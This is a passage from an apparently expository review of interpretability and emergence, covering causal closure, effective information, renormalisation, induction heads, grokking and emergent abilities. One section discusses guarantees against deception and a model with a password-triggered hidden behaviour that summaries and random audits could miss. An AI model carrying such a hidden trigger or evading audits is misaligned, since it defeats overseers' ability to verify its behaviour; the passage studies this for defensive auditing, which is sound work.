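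It is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. If a one-layer map predicts 90% of swaps and an eight-layer map predicts all of them, researchers must judge whether the last 10% justifies seven more layers. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for the name task because their accuracy rises as the model learns, but admit they can't formally justify this intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even they may have computed part of the answer themselves.

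## Choosing summary variables that make the detail irrelevant

Causal abstraction tests an algorithm that somebody has already proposed. Researchers in physics and complexity science start without one and look for summary variables whose current values predict their later values. If the underlying detail wouldn't improve that prediction, it can be dropped without loss.

### Three kinds of closure

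*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) bases a theory of such summaries on a comparison with software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, whatever the electrons in the transistors are doing. The theory sets out when a system that nobody programmed also has high-level variables related in this way.

Let $X_t$ be the detailed state of a system at time $t$ and $Z_t = f(X_t)$ a summary of it. The summary has informational closure if

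$$I(Z_{\text{past}};\, Z_{\text{future}}) = I(X_{\text{past}};\, Z_{\text{future}}).$$

$I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that the detailed history predicts the summary's future no better than the summary's own history does.

A summary is causally closed if setting it gives as much control over its future as setting the detail would. To test this, we group histories into "causal states", where two histories belong to the same state if they give the same odds for every possible future. We group the summary's own histories by what they imply for its future, then group the detailed histories by what they imply for the summary's future. The summary is causally closed if the two sets of causal states match one to one. Rosas and colleagues prove that causal and informational closure are equivalent. They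 add that the states are causal in the full sense only if $X$ includes everything that affects the system. Otherwise, they are a best guess from the available data.

The ε-machine of a process is the simplest model that reproduces its statistics. It consists of the process's causal states and the probabilities of moving between them. A summary is computationally closed if its ε-machine is a coarse-graining of the ε-machine for the detailed process. We can then get a theory of the summary by simplifying the theory of the detailed process. For summaries of the present state, informational closure implies computational closure, but the reverse doesn't hold.

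### Four states in two groups

Suppose a system has four states, a1 and a2 in group A, and b1 and b2 in group B. At each step it leaves group A with probability 0.2 and group B with probability 0.3, whichever of the group's states it is in. When it changes group, it is equally likely to land in either of the new group's states. Otherwise it stays in the same state.

If the system is in A now, the probability that it will be in A two steps later is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. This is true whether the system starts in a1 or a2, so we only need to know the group, and the summary is closed in all three senses.

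If the probability of leaving A changes to 0.4 from a2 but stays at 0.2 from a1, the detail matters again. Someone who sees only the groups can recover part of that detail from the system's history, because a long stay in A suggests that the system is in a1.

| Steps spent in A so far | Chance of leaving at the next step |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 30.0% |
| 2 | 28.6% |
| 3 | 27.2% |
| 10 | 21.4% |

These forecasts are still worse than those of someone who can see the state. A badly chosen summary can also be harder to describe than the system it summarises. Here, the detailed system has four states, but the best model of the groups alone needs a separate causal state for every possible length of stay in A, and that length has no upper limit.

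For systems whose next step depends only on the present state, the test for closure is strong lumpability, which requires all the states in a group to have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups. Algorithms exist for finding such groupings, which is useful because the number of possible groupings grows quickly, from 15 for four states to 115,975 for ten.

### From gas molecules to stored memories

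A summary variable is closed if its current value is as useful for predicting its future values as the full detailed state. A standard model of diffusion has such a variable. In the model, a gas fills two connected chambers, and at each step one randomly chosen molecule may switch sides. With 40 molecules, the system has about 1.1 trillion detailed states, but the number of molecules in the left chamber takes only 41 values. This number is closed because the probability that it rises or falls depends on how many molecules are in each chamber, not on which ones.

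A useless summary can easily be closed too. If part of a system is pure noise, a summary that records only the noise is closed, because no amount of detail helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues use ε-machines to exclude such cases. The ε-machine for pure noise has a single state, as does the one for a summary that never changes, so they count both summaries as trivial. Even so, the review *Emergence* (2025) finds it unclear how the three closures relate to the older idea that emergence involves something new.

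The neural example in the paper is a Hopfield network, a classic model of memory in which every neuron is either on (1) or off (−1) and influences the others. To store $m$ patterns $p^1, \dots, p^m$ in $n$ neurons, we set the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$ to

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\mu=1}^{m} p_i^{\mu}\,p_j^{\mu}.$$

The summary consists of the overlaps between the network's current state and each stored pattern:

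$$Z^{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^{\mu} X_i.$$

An overlap is 1 if the network shows that pattern exactly and close to 0 if its state has nothing to do with the pattern. The total input to neuron $j$, which determines how likely it is to be on at the next step, works out as

$$h_j = \sum_i w_{ij} X_i = \sum_{\mu} p_j^{\mu} Z^{\mu}.$$

The right-hand side no longer depends on the individual neurons. In a network of 1,000 neurons with five stored patterns, five numbers therefore predict their own next values as well as all 1,000 neurons could. Rosas and colleagues conclude that the network retrieves memories at a level above its neurons.

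The result is exact, but we can learn little from it about trained networks. The weights come from a formula that builds the patterns in, so the right summary variables are known in advance. Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges* reports that the researchers considered networks like those used in machine learning, which overstates the similarity in this one case. The theory also assumes a process whose statistics don't change over time, so anyone applying it to a language model must first decide whether "time" means layers or tokens. Rosas and colleagues themselves say that the theory is hard to apply to data from large systems because large ε-machines are difficult to estimate.

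### Can a summary have more causal power than the detail?

The current value of a closed summary predicts its future value as well as the low-level detail does. In 2013, the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi made the stronger claim that a higher level can carry more causal information than the level below. Hoel calls this causal emergence.

Their measure is effective information. We set a system to each of its possible states with equal probability and measure how many bits its state then carries about the next one:

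$$EI = I(X_t;\, X_{t+1}) \quad \text{with } X_t \text{ set uniformly at random}.$$

Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three at random, and from the fourth it always stays put. Its effective information is 0.81 bits. If we group the first three states into one, we get a two-state system that always stays in its current state, and its effective information is 1 bit. The summary scores higher because it leaves out the random movement among the first three states.

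The comparison changes the interventions along with the description, however. Setting four states uniformly puts the system into the fourth state a quarter of the time, but setting two groups uniformly puts it there half the time. If we use the same interventions for both descriptions, the advantage disappears:

| How often we set the system to the fourth state | Bits carried by the four states | Bits carried by the two groups |
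| --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter of the time | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Half the time | 1 | 1 |

Under any single choice of interventions, a summary can't carry more information than the detail we compute it from. Causal emergence in this example therefore depends on treating the uniform distribution over interventions as the right one at each level separately. This has some justification, since an experimenter who can only choose between groups would naturally randomise over groups. But it is a convention about experiments that a reductionist need not accept.

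Quanta Magazine reports that Hoel and Renzo Comolatti later tried twelve measures of causation from the literature and found causal emergence in some systems with each one. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the finding depends on a peculiarity of the effective information formula, but it doesn't by itself settle how to match interventions across levels. The physicist Chris Adami remains unconvinced, telling the magazine that "the macroscale is just degrees of freedom that you've invented."

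Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) apply effective information to artificial networks in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*. They argue that measures based on a dataset change with the dataset, whereas a network's ability to generalise must depend on something in the network itself. In some very small networks, they replaced each layer's normal activations with random noise and measured how much information reached the next layer. One network classified irises, and another sorted handwritten digits from 0 to 4, shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. Effective information changed most while the networks were learning fastest, and stayed roughly flat once they had begun to overfit.

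These measurements track neurons and layers through training, but they don't show that a summary of the network has more causal power than its neurons. Effective information also uses a uniform distribution, which gives every combination of activations equal weight. This is an awkward choice for a trained network, since most random combinations never occur on real inputs.

A few researchers have used neural networks to search for good summaries of other systems. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, trained a network on brain scans of people watching film clips, and it reduced the activity to a single variable. Such a search needs a safeguard because a summary that throws away nearly everything can score well just by staying the same, as *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) points out. *Reconciling emergences*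 (2020) defines causal emergence differently, by decomposing the information that the parts of a system carry about its future, and its tests need only observed data.

### Removing every second magnet

Exactly closed summaries are rare, and researchers usually have to guess them. Physicists use renormalisation to simplify a system step by step while keeping track of the effects of the parts they remove.

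The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising chain, a row of tiny magnets, or spins, that point up ($s = 1$) or down ($s = -1$). Neighbours prefer to point the same way, and the coupling $K$ measures how strongly. The probability of any arrangement is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(K\sum_i s_i s_{i+1}\Big).$$

Suppose we only care about spins 1, 3, 5 and so on. To remove spin 2, we add up the contributions from its two possible directions:

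$$e^{K(s_1+s_3)} + e^{-K(s_1+s_3)} = 2\cosh\big(K(s_1+s_3)\big).$$

This equals $2\cosh 2K$ if spins 1 and 3 agree and 2 if they disagree. A direct coupling $K'$ between spins 1 and 3 would have the same effect if $e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K$, which we can rewrite as

$$\tanh K' = (\tanh K)^2.$$

The result is another Ising chain, with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. It gives the remaining spins exactly the same probabilities as the original chain. A coupling of 1 becomes about 0.66 after one step and 0.35 after two.

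We can also add a weak magnetic field $h$ that slightly favours "up". The field biased each removed spin upwards, and that spin biased its neighbours upwards in turn, so the field on the remaining spins has to grow to make up for the loss. One step gives $h' \approx h\,(1 + \tanh 2K)$.

| Original spacing of the remaining spins | Coupling | Field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.020 |
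| 4 | 0.35 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.059 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.072 |

Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under coarse-graining, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it stays about the same. Here the coupling is irrelevant, so spins 16 places apart hardly affect each other. The field is relevant at first, when it nearly doubles with each step, and becomes marginal as the coupling shrinks. Whether a quantity is relevant therefore depends on the scale. Its size is a bad guide to its relevance, since the field starts at a hundredth of the coupling and ends up several times larger than the coupling.

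### A research agenda for neural networks

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, February 2026) proposes building interpretability tools on this model. The twelve researchers, including Rosas, don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics. They think renormalisation raises questions that current methods don't address, above all what the discarded detail could still do.

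They call coarse-graining implicit when the network does it itself and explicit when researchers do it to the network. Their clearest example of implicit coarse-graining is diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. The noise level provides a ready-made scale, because a very noisy image retains only its overall composition and the model fills in edges and textures as the noise decreases.

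There are several ways to define scale in a language model, and none is obviously best. One is by the length of text over which a feature stays the same. Topic, speaker and emotional tone change slowly, while grammar and word choice change from token to token. Another uses a kernel, which measures how similarly a network treats two inputs. Physicists break the kernel down into patterns, rank them by strength and treat the weakest as fine detail. The two scales may not agree, and Greenspan and colleagues regard relating them as a core problem.

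Every coarse-graining also needs a cutoff, a level of detail below which it ignores structure. A trained network has an implicit cutoff, because limited data and capacity keep it from learning finer structure. An interpretability tool adds an explicit one, such as the number of features in a sparse autoencoder. Ideally, the tool's cutoff is no finer than the network's, because a finer one will produce distinctions that the network never learned.

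The property that Greenspan and colleagues most want is separation of scales. Let $c$ be the summary, $d$ the discarded detail and $O$ some behaviour that matters, such as whether a model deceives its user. Separation of scales means that

$$|O(c,d) - O(c,d')| \le \varepsilon$$

for any two versions of the detail, $d$ and $d'$. A researcher who had proved this could ignore $d$ with a clear conscience, since nothing hidden there could change the behaviour by more than $\varepsilon$. Current tools offer no such bound. A sparse autoencoder comes with an average reconstruction error, which doesn't limit what the unreconstructed part might do on a particular input.

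### Features that split

Sparse autoencoders can represent concepts at different levels of detail, depending on the size of their dictionary. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the dictionary is larger. They compare this to quantities in physics that look identical at low resolution but distinct at higher resolution.

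The penalty on active features makes splitting untidy in practice. Suppose that text about Einstein produces the activation pattern $s + e$, where $s$ is a "scientist" direction, $e$ is specific to Einstein, and the two are at right angles and of length 1. If an autoencoder has one feature for each direction, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If it uses a single feature pointing along $s + e$, the penalty is only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, for the same reconstruction. Training therefore favours an Einstein feature that absorbs the "scientist" part, and the general feature stops activating on text about Einstein. The general feature then represents "scientists other than those with a feature of their own", which makes it a poor summary variable.

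Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025 and named after Russian nesting dolls, partly address this. Training requires the first few features in the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. In simplified form, the reconstruction error is

$$\sum_{m} \big\|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\big\|^2,$$

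where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ features and the sum runs over the chosen group sizes. The smallest group has no room for an Einstein feature, so its "scientist" feature has to respond to Einstein as well. One autoencoder then contains both coarse and fine descriptions.

This is still some way from renormalisation. When we removed spins from the chain, we could calculate the new coupling from the old one with a formula. Nobody has a comparable rule for deriving the connections between coarse features from those between fine ones. Greenspan and colleagues also doubt that dictionary size alone determines the right scale, and they leave open whether such splits follow the network's own scales or miss them entirely.

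### What researchers have shown so far

The firmest results that Greenspan and colleagues review concern simplified networks. Very wide networks behave, under certain conditions, like a well-understood statistical method, in which the fraction of a pattern that the network learns is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2/n}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the pattern's strength in the kernel, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data and $n$ is the number of examples. If $\sigma^2/n$ is 0.01, the network learns 99% of a pattern of strength 1 and about 1% of a pattern of strength 0.0001. Jessica Howard and colleagues removed the unlearnable patterns one level of detail at a time, as in renormalisation, and found that their combined effect amounts to a change in the noise level. For many real datasets, the resulting theory predicts how errors fall as the number of examples grows.

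There is also evidence of separate scales in diffusion models. Researchers added noise to an image and had the model remove it. Using an artificial dataset with a known hierarchy, they predicted that the image would keep its original class up to a critical amount of noise and then abruptly lose it. They confirmed this on real data. Related work on artificial languages found that a limited training set restricts how far back in a text a model can pick up correlations. This limit is an implicit cutoff of the kind the agenda assumes.

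Earlier attempts to link neural networks to renormalisation have had disappointing results. In 2014, Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab argued that an older type of network, the restricted Boltzmann machine, carries out a known renormalisation scheme as it learns. Later studies found that, without extra assumptions, the machine's representations don't always capture the large-scale features physicists want.

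Most of the rest is a proposal. Greenspan and colleagues want a toy model of renormalisation, to serve the same purpose that small models of superposition served in developing sparse autoencoders, and a general tool that extracts descriptions of real networks at several scales. They sketch both but leave building them to future work. They acknowledge that there is much less research on explicit coarse-graining than on the implicit kind, although an auditor would use explicit tools. Nobody has yet proved separation of scales for a behaviour such as deception in a large language model.

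### Networks have no agreed distance

In the Ising chain, spins influence only their neighbours, so removing one spin affects just the two beside it. Renormalisation relies on this limited effect. Even in a flat grid, removing every second spin creates direct couplings between distant spins. Physicists can drop these couplings, but the simplified model is then no longer exact.

It isn't clear what "near" means in a neural network. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, and we could shuffle them, along with their weights, without changing any output. Tokens have an order, but attention heads can connect any two of them, so a name on the first page of a document may determine the last word. A coarse-graining based on the wrong notion of distance would mix things that the network keeps separate.

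Greenspan and colleagues accept this and expect researchers to discover the right notion of distance from data. Inputs might count as close when the network processes them similarly, or when they are near each other in a graph of related texts. One information-theoretic method finds summary variables by identifying the properties of a region that best predict regions beyond a surrounding buffer zone, and physicists have extended it from regular grids to irregular graphs. Greenspan and colleagues also point out that in physics, many different ways of coarse-graining a system lead to the same large-scale theory. It is not known whether this holds for neural networks, and so far the argument rests on the analogy with physics.

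### Small details that decide rare cases

Living things often need some low-level detail to affect what happens at higher levels. Quanta Magazine gives the example of genes, where most mutations don't affect a person's health but changing a single letter of DNA can be catastrophic. Rosas wonders whether organisms benefit from such "leaky" emergence.

Leaks are a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee. A language model might behave normally unless its input contains a certain password, which occurs in one text in a million. If a direction in its activations has the value 10 when the password is present and 0 otherwise, the variance of that direction is only about 0.0001, so a method that ranks directions by variance will discard it. Requiring approximate closure doesn't prevent this either. Learning whether the password is present provides on average about 0.00002 bits per text,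 so a summary that omits it predicts almost as well as the full detail, even though the omitted direction determines the model's behaviour on texts with the password.

A similar problem arises in physics, where a "dangerously irrelevant" quantity shrinks under coarse-graining but still decisively affects large-scale behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues list this among the ways their programme could fail. They recommend choosing which behaviours to preserve with safety in mind, and judging a direction's relevance by its effect on those behaviours rather than by its share of the variance. By that standard, the password direction is highly relevant. Researchers would then disturb the discarded directions and check that the chosen behaviours hardly change.

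In the password example, this check would succeed if someone happened to push that particular direction far enough. A large model has so many directions and combinations of directions that random disturbances could easily miss the one that matters. A proof would cover them all, but small errors can accumulate through the layers. Greenspan and colleagues expect strict separation of scales first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They consider a probabilistic bound more achievable for real systems, but such a bound could still allow an exception for one text in a million.

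## Explaining behaviour by how the network was trained

The explanations so far describe a network after training. How the network was trained may provide a shorter explanation. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. Engineers understand the code, teach it to students and adapt it to new problems, but nobody can say in comparable terms how the weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

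### What the recipe leaves open

Lillicrap and Kording argue that some tasks, such as recognising objects, can't be compressed into a short list of rules. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules can't lose. Nobody has such a list for Go, where a few rules help but adding more would still improve play a great deal. Recognising objects is more like Go because it relies on many facts that no general principle implies, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. A network that recognises thousands of kinds of object must store a lot of this information.

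The architecture, the training objective and the rule for adjusting the weights are short parts of the recipe, but the fourth part, the data, is enormous. Lillicrap and Kording accept that researchers can point to a dataset but can't convey everything in it. This limits what the recipe explains, because the same code can produce a classifier of birds or of X-rays, depending on the data. Researchers can't tell from the code why a bird classifier mistakes a heron for a stork.

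They also suggest a test for compact descriptions of trained networks. A good enough description would let programmers write a strong Go player without training a network. Olah and colleagues passed a small version of this test by setting the weights of curve detectors by hand.

A more basic objection is that the same training recipe can produce networks that differ in important ways. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. On 40-digit numbers, the models of many sizes fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. The recipe therefore determines the odds of each outcome, but researchers still have to examine a particular network to find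 out which outcome it represents.

### Induction heads

The formation of induction heads is the best-studied case of a mechanism appearing during a language model's training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt without any change to its weights.

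An induction head depends on another attention head in an earlier layer. Suppose a story mentions "the Dursleys", and the model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys".

1. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "leys" now carries the record "preceded by urs".
2. When "urs" comes up again later in the story, the induction head looks for a token with that record. It finds "leys" and makes the model more likely to write "leys" next.

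The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so the model can't be using a stored table of common phrases. It can also make predictions worse. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", it makes the model worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In models with more than one layer, the gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 over a short stretch of training, roughly from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the correct token receives about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same stretch, and the loss briefly fell faster, which produced a bump in the loss curve.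 One-layer models showed none of these changes.

Timing alone doesn't show that the heads cause the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. An attention head chooses where to attend by comparing lists of numbers called keys, one for each token. They replaced the key of token $j$ with a mixture

$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $s$ between 0 and 1. Each key now contains information about the previous token, so a single layer can do the work of two.

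| Type of evidence | Result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Heads and in-context learning appear together in dozens of models | Something else, such as learning to combine layers, could cause both |
| Mixed keys | One-layer models acquire in-context learning, and deeper ones acquire it earlier | Large models may also use other mechanisms |
| Ablation | Small models without MLPs lose almost all in-context learning | There were no ablations of the largest models |
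| Examples | In a 13-billion-parameter model, heads that copy random tokens also help with translation and simple patterns | The examples cover only a few tasks |

Olsson and colleagues called the case strong for small models and circumstantial for large ones. Later work has weakened the case for large models, partly because "in-context learning" has two meanings. Most researchers use the term to mean few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from examples. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt.

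Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose activations represent the task, such as naming a capital. Some heads score fairly high on both measures, so when they ablated one kind of head, they left the strongest heads of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it severely. Removing induction heads did affect the loss gap that Olsson and colleagues had measured, so the original result partly reflects the choice of measure.

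Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, and speculated that models need the simpler mechanism to learn the more complex one. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea by training a billion-parameter model without counting its loss on the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could predict. After 5,000 steps, this model could continue a repeated random sequence only 13.3% of the time, against 93.7% for an ordinary model. Ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect.

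The altered model showed no bump, but it still developed few-shot learning. On 34 tasks whose answers the model couldn't copy from the examples, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%, and both began to improve at about the same time. These scores are low, and the altered model still had some weak induction heads, but the result makes it hard to argue that few-shot learning depends on the sudden change.

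In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short random sequences and their copies to the training text. This strengthened induction heads but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. Ablating the strongest induction heads hurt performance most in models trained only on natural text, so a mechanism can be more active in one model than in another but matter less to its performance.

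Induction heads still matter a great deal for tasks that resemble copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing them reduced two small models to chance performance on artificial sequences. Researchers have also made progress in explaining when these heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer and proves that its training is confined to 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. Three of these dimensions account for the induction head, and the time it takes to form grows with the square of the text's length.

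### How a network learns to add on a clock

Some networks memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly start to get new examples right, which researchers call grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where totals restart from 0 at 113, as hours do on a clock. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

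The algorithm is easier to follow with a smaller clock. To add 3 and 5 modulo 7, we place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle. The number 3 is three sevenths of a turn from 0, and 5 is five sevenths. Together they make eight sevenths, which is the same position as one seventh, so the answer is 1.

The network represents each position by a cosine and a sine. For 3 these are −0.90 and 0.43, and for 5 they are −0.22 and −0.97. It then combines them according to a standard identity,

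$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

which gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62, the cosine of one seventh of a turn. A matching identity gives the sine. Finally, the network compares this position with every possible answer $c$. It does so at several frequencies $k$, which means going around the circle $k$ times as fast, and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(8-c)}{7}\right).$$

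| Possible answer | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

The waves all peak together at the correct answer and largely cancel out elsewhere. Using several frequencies matters more on a larger clock. With a modulus of 113 and only $k=1$, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network in the study used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

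Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies throughout the weights and activations. Removing any one of them from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. This is a far more complete explanation than anyone has given for a behaviour of a large language model.

Knowing the algorithm also let them track how it developed during training. They calculated two losses for saved versions of the network. The restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the five key frequencies. The excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when it can't use those frequencies.

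| Phase | Epochs | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall, while restricted loss and loss on unseen pairs stay high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while ordinary training and test losses barely change |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Restricted loss keeps falling and loss on unseen pairs suddenly drops |

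The rise in excluded loss shows that the network increasingly relies on the key frequencies even for examples it has memorised. The general algorithm has therefore formed well before the jump. The jump comes when the network loses its memorised answers, apparently because of weight decay, a part of the training rule that constantly shrinks the weights. The general algorithm gets the same answers with smaller weights. In Nanda and colleagues' study, the jump never happened in networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes the process as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

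This explains why the network changed suddenly, but nobody could have used these measures to predict the change the first time, because calculating them requires the key frequencies, which the researchers took from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

Similar analysis has worked on other tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same trigonometric method in a model that generates images of the answers. Modular multiplication had looked much messier until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that networks convert it into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 3 is $3^1$ and 5 is $3^5$, so their product is $3^6$, which equals 1. The waves are over these exponents, but earlier researchers had looked for them over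 the numbers themselves. Such findings may not carry over to other training settings, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that changing the settings can lead to a different mechanism for the same task.

### Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Grokking is a jump during the training of one network. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, described jumps between models of different sizes. They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

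Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, a model must get them all right, and its errors are independent:

| Accuracy on each token | Chance that all ten are right |
| --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

The model improves steadily at writing individual tokens, but its score on whole answers jumps. When Schaeffer and colleagues used measures that give partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that a pass mark also produces a jump, from fail to pass, even when the underlying score rises smoothly with the logarithm of model size.

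This doesn't account for every case. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and some translation, that still show jumps under other measures. It also criticises the criterion that Schaeffer and colleagues used to conclude that most measures in a large benchmark showed no emergent abilities. Under that criterion, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not count as emergence.

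*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by training loss instead of size. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain value. This also held for continuous measures, such as the probability a model gave to the correct answer. The finding usefully links performance to progress in training, but it does not explain the mechanism behind the threshold.

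Zhao and colleagues suggest how a real jump can come from a gradual change. Suppose that every training run ends with either 0% or 90% accuracy, and that making the model larger raises the chance of reaching 90% from 40% to 60%. The average accuracy rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common result jumps from 0% to 90%. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they see only one of the possible results for each size.

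In the addition experiment, some seeds gave smooth curves and others gave sudden jumps. The first successes appeared abruptly once a model had three layers or two attention heads per layer, though most models of that size still failed. The results still fell into two clusters when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a smooth measure of loss. They found similar clusters on multiple-choice questions after resetting the final attention layer and output layer of a model with half a billion parameters and training it further with 80 seeds. This is weaker evidence about large models than repeating their entire training dozens of times, which would cost far too much.

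Researchers can now agree that a jump in an all-or-nothing score is poor evidence of a sudden change inside a model, but the small-scale experiments make it hard to dismiss all jumps as artefacts of scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) adds that several smooth measures can change abruptly at the same time. It is unclear how many jumps in large models are of this kind, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes whether they are sudden as contested. Some jumps may not involve a new ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute them to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language.

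### Many small jumps can make a smooth curve

Language models' overall loss falls smoothly as they grow, roughly following a power law. This is compatible with sudden gains in particular skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most useful ones first.

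For example, suppose that each prediction needs one skill, and that the share of predictions needing skill $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}.$$

Half of all predictions need the first skill, a sixth need the second, a twelfth need the third, and so on. If a model fails only on predictions that need a skill it lacks, it fails on $1/(n+1)$ of predictions after learning the first $n$ skills.

| Skills learned | Predictions that fail | Improvement from the latest skill |
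| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 10% | 1.1 points |
| 99 | 1% | 0.01 points |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.0001 points |

Having ten times as many skills cuts failures by about a factor of ten, so failures follow a power law. The effect of learning the hundredth skill would be too small to notice in the overall curve, but a benchmark that tested only that skill would jump from failure to success. More generally, if the frequency of the $k$th skill falls as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the loss remaining after learning $n$ skills falls as $n^{-\alpha}$.

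Michaud and colleagues confirmed this pattern on an artificial dataset of many small logic tasks. For language models, they grouped predictions that would push the weights in similar directions during training. One such group contained predictions that continue a numbered list. These groups are only candidates for quanta. The quanta model also assumes that the frequencies of skills follow a particular distribution, which is hard to verify in ordinary text. If every network learned skills in strict order of usefulness, it would also be hard to explain why some of Zhao and colleagues' seeds succeed where others fail.

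### Measuring how much freedom the weights have

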